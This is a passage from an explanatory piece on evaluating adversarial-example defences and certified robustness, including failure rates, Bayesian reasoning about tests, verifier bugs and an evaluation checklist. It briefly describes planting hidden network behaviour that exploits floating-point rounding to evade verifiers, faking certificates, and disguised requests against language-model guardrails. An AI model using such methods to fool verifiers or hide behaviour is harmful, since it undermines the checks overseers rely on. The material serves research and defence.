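AutoAdvExBench, the 2025 benchmark for AI agents, gives a better idea of the number of defences. To build it, Carlini and colleagues used a language model to pick out papers that might propose a defence, and it found 1,652. They told it to include doubtful cases, so the true number is probably lower. They also counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective.

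The thirty known failures are about 2% of the 1,652 defences. The true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2%, if all the other defences work, to 100%, if none do. The few defences that have survived strong attacks lower the upper limit only slightly. The failure rate is similarly uncertain for the 211 clearly distinct defences with public code, because even if all thirty failures belonged to that group, six out of seven would have no published break.

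Carlini and colleagues estimated in their 2019 guidelines that one paper re-tested defences for every ten that proposed one. Researchers get little credit for breaking a single defence, so they tend to look for faults that many defences share. In 2024 Carlini wrote that hundreds of people could do this work, and offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defence at a top security conference before he did.

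### Objections to presuming failure

Re-testers may choose defences that look weak. Carlini, for example, examined SABRE because its figures were impossible. The 2018 study is less prone to this bias because it covered every ICLR paper that met its criteria, but there were only nine. Even if those nine had been a random sample of all defences, seven failures would be compatible with a true failure rate between about 40% and 97%.

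Selective publication can bias the record in either direction. An attacker who breaks an obscure defence may not bother to publish the result, and one who tries and fails has even less to publish, so both failures and successes of defences go unreported. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

A defence can still be useful if its measured robustness is lower than claimed. In Croce and Hein's tests of models without randomness, the median gap between the two figures was only about four percentage points. Most variants of adversarial training lost a few points, while many defences that relied on an unusual mechanism lost nearly all their claimed robustness. Almost any author's figure is therefore probably somewhat too high, and a defence that relies on a new mechanism will probably fail.

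Some defences may be worth having because they stop weak attackers. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, for example, MELON greatly reduced the share of human attacks that succeeded. Carlini thinks conferences should accept more defence papers with modest claims of this kind. He thinks reviewers reward claims that a defence works under every threat model, and that those claims are usually false.

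A defence that claims only limited robustness must still assume a realistic attacker. The 2019 guidelines allow a defence to assume that attackers cannot see the model's weights, but not that they are unaware of the defence. Other researchers had cited Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors to justify assuming unaware attackers, and the guidelines record that Carlini and Wagner regret not making the study's purpose clearer.

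### Why honest authors report inflated figures

Carlini blames incentives for bad evaluations and does not believe that anyone does them deliberately. Someone who has spent six months building a defence has little reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave them without a paper. Good attacks also take time, and few reviewers demand them.

These incentives affect when authors stop testing. They revise the defence if an attack succeeds, but if it fails they have a publishable result and can stop, even if the attack failed because of a mistake. The 2019 guidelines warn that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error, and advise authors to try as hard as possible to prove themselves wrong.

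This account is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of experienced researchers. Neither Carlini nor the guidelines present data on how long authors attack their own defences or how many they abandon after breaking them. A stronger attack can only lower a figure, so re-tests would mostly find inflated figures whatever the authors' motives, and the direction of the errors does not show whether the account is right.

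The evidence that reviewers miss faults is firmer. Carlini describes a paper accepted by the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, a year before SABRE, that reported an attack success rate of about 30% at an L∞ budget of 2.5. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1 would have let the attacker replace any picture with any other. The paper also claimed that an attacker could not fool the classifier by overwriting the central 90% of a picture, where almost all of an MNIST digit lies. Both this paper and SABRE passed review with obvious faults, but two cases can't show how often that happens.

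Carlini attributes such lapses partly to a shortage of expert reviewers. He estimated in 2020 that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each recently received between 50 and 100 papers proposing defences, so some were bound to go to reviewers who had never evaluated a defence.

Most faults are harder to see than an impossible budget. When a paper reports that an attack failed, a reviewer usually cannot tell from the text whether the defence stopped it or the authors ran it badly. Zimmermann and colleagues write that readers who don't study the evaluation code can do little more than look for signs of a serious error.

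### What a passed test is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much confidence a reader should take from the authors' own tests. Suppose that 10% of new defences are sound, meaning that their true robustness is close to the reported figure. Sound defences pass their authors' tests 95% of the time, and unsound ones pass 80% of the time because the attacks are weak. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a defence is sound if it has passed:

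$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.10\times 0.95}{0.10\times 0.95 + 0.90\times 0.80} = \frac{0.095}{0.815}\approx 0.12$$

The pass raises the reader's confidence that the defence is sound from 10% to only about 12%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 new defences, of which 100 are sound, and adds two stricter tests.

| Share of unsound defences that pass | Sound defences that pass | Unsound defences that pass | Chance that a defence that passed is sound |
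|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95 | 720 | 12% |
| 20% | 95 | 180 | 35% |
| 1% | 95 | 9 | 91% |

A test that stops four out of five unsound defences is much better than the first, but about two thirds of the defences that pass it are still unsound, because so many were unsound to begin with. The share of defences that are sound before testing matters as much as the test. If half of all new defences were sound, a pass would raise confidence to 54% on the weakest test and 83% on the middle one. This is a reason to give more credit to a new variant of adversarial training than to an untried mechanism.

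An independent re-test can provide more evidence than the original evaluation. Suppose a defence passes its authors' weak test, and a second team then attacks it with methods that only 20% of unsound defences survive. If the defence passes again, the probability that it is sound rises from 12% to about 39%. This assumes that the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, since repeating the first team's attack with the same mistake would add no evidence.

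Nobody can tell from published papers how often authors' own tests catch an unsound defence, because authors rarely publish a defence that fails those tests. Of 13 original evaluations, 11 failed the binarization test, which suggests that many authors' tests are too weak to catch an unsound defence. But other researchers had already broken most of those defences, so the sample is limited evidence about evaluations in general.

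### Certified robustness as an alternative

Certified robustness replaces the search for adversarial examples with a proof that none exists within the budget. One of the simplest methods, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of a network can take. Suppose a classifier labels a two-pixel picture correctly as long as the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.3 is positive. If the budget lets the attacker set x₁ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the lowest possible score is

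$$3(0.4) - 2(0.3) - 0.3 = 0.3$$

This is still positive, so no allowed change can alter the label, however clever the attacker.

Larger networks are harder to verify because the intervals become too wide. Suppose a network calculates ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s), where ReLU sets negative values to zero and s is between −1 and 1. The first term lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic allows a difference as low as −1. But the difference is never negative, because both terms depend on the same s. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs like this to make hard test cases. Verifiers, the programs that carry out such proofs, can get tighter limits by splitting the problem into cases, but this can take a very long time.

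*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives certified accuracy as the main measure in this research. This is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust, and it is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

#### What a guarantee costs

Certified networks are less accurate and are usually certified for smaller budgets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for networks trained to be easy to certify. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The last column gives the share of images that the verifier had not finished checking after 1,000 seconds.

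| Data set and L∞ budget | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. The certified network is about 36 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. The difference in robustness is harder to judge, because the certified network's 35.49% is a lower bound and the adversarially trained network's 73.71% is an upper bound. Other certified networks may also do better at this budget. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) states that the clear leaders at this budget are methods that limit how quickly a network's output can change.

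A certificate covers only the picture and the kind of change it was proved for. The 2019 guidelines contrast this with cryptography, where a proof can cover every possible message. Certificates for 10,000 test pictures guarantee nothing about the next picture a user submits, although the operator can run the verifier on that picture too.

#### Rounding errors

Most robustness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) used this rounding to find adversarial examples within the distance that a certificate had declared safe. Some were within it by a margin visible only in the 13th decimal place. Errors this small refute the guarantee as stated but make little practical difference.

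*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) warns that a dishonest company could exploit rounding to produce fake certificates for a test set it had seen in advance. It also offers a corrected version of randomised smoothing that needs almost no extra computation.

The order of a calculation matters too. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000, because the format cannot represent −99,999,999, and adding 100,000,000 then gives 0. A network can therefore behave differently on the computer that runs it than in the verifier's calculation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) planted hidden behaviour in networks that appeared only under certain conditions of this kind. One verifier, MIPVerify, missed it in three of the study's four attacks. These attacks require someone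 to build the network dishonestly, so they mainly matter for certificates of models from untrusted suppliers.

#### Faulty verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs. Troxell and colleagues tested five leading ones on networks whose robustness they had already worked out mathematically. Several verifiers wrongly reported that robust networks were not robust, often because of rounding when the budget was just below the exact limit. Such errors make a defence look worse than it is. In a separate test, one popular verifier wrongly reported that networks were robust, and its developers have since fixed the bug.

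General-purpose tools for checking software did worse. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested seven such tools on 912 problems involving neural-network code. Most runs reached no conclusion. Of the 970 definite answers, 213 were wrong, which is about 22% of those answers and 3% of all results. Nearly all the errors were false alarms, and the tools declared unsafe code safe only ten times.

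The results of the 2026 competition of specialised verifiers are more reassuring about the best tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 cases and had one recorded error. NeuralSAT had 94 errors, and Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955. These counts include answers that lacked a required counterexample, so they do not show how many false guarantees the tools gave.

The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a network as not robust has to produce a working counterexample. A false guarantee can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs of their guarantees that other programs could check.

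Despite these failures, a certificate deserves more trust than an attack that found no adversarial examples, because a single counterexample would refute the certificate. The reader still needs to know which verifier produced it and whether the proof accounted for rounding errors.

### Questions to put to a paper

The 2019 guidelines list common faults in evaluations of defences that lack a proof. The table puts some of their advice as questions, each with a fault that asking it would have exposed.

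| Question | Fault it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| Does the attacker know about the defence? | The High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser faced only attackers who were unaware of it |
| Did the attack cover the whole defence? | Testers attacked the network behind the sparse Fourier defence but left out the compression |
| Does accuracy fall to chance at a huge budget? | SABRE kept over 60% on MNIST at 0.5, where 10% is the limit |
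| Does an attack with no limit always succeed? | The authors' attack on LID never did |
| Do white-box attacks beat black-box ones? | Thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but 67% on examples from another network |
| Do more steps leave the result unchanged? | Accuracy for the ensemble diversity defence fell from 48% to 10% with more and larger steps |
| Did the attack average over any randomness? | ME-Net fell from 35% to 15% once it did |
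| Did the tests include attacks not used in training? | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30% under a new attack |
| How does the defence treat harmless inputs? | AdvQDet's paper did not report false alarms, which proved very common for some traffic signs |
| Are the code and the trained model public? | The numerical fault in the error-correcting codes defence was visible only in the code |

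Carlini and colleagues already knew that the evaluations of the denoiser, LID and thermometer encoding were faulty when they wrote the list of questions, so these cases are not an independent test of it. The other cases are better evidence that the questions work, because re-testers exposed the faults in them only in 2020 or later.

As a rule of thumb, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 reach full strength within 100 or 1,000 steps, so a paper that tests with only ten should explain why. If a defence is random, the authors should also fix the randomness and attack it again. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty. A paper that compares itself with an older defence should use the lowest figure anyone has measured for that defence, so if re-testers have cut a claim of 99% to 80%, it should use 80%.

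Carlini and colleagues stress that some of the strongest defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, do not meet every item on their list, and that a useless defence could probably meet them all. They also expected the common faults to change after 2019. For a guardrail on a language model, for example, a reader should also ask whether it was given the attacker's disguised request or the plain request behind it, which the list does not cover.
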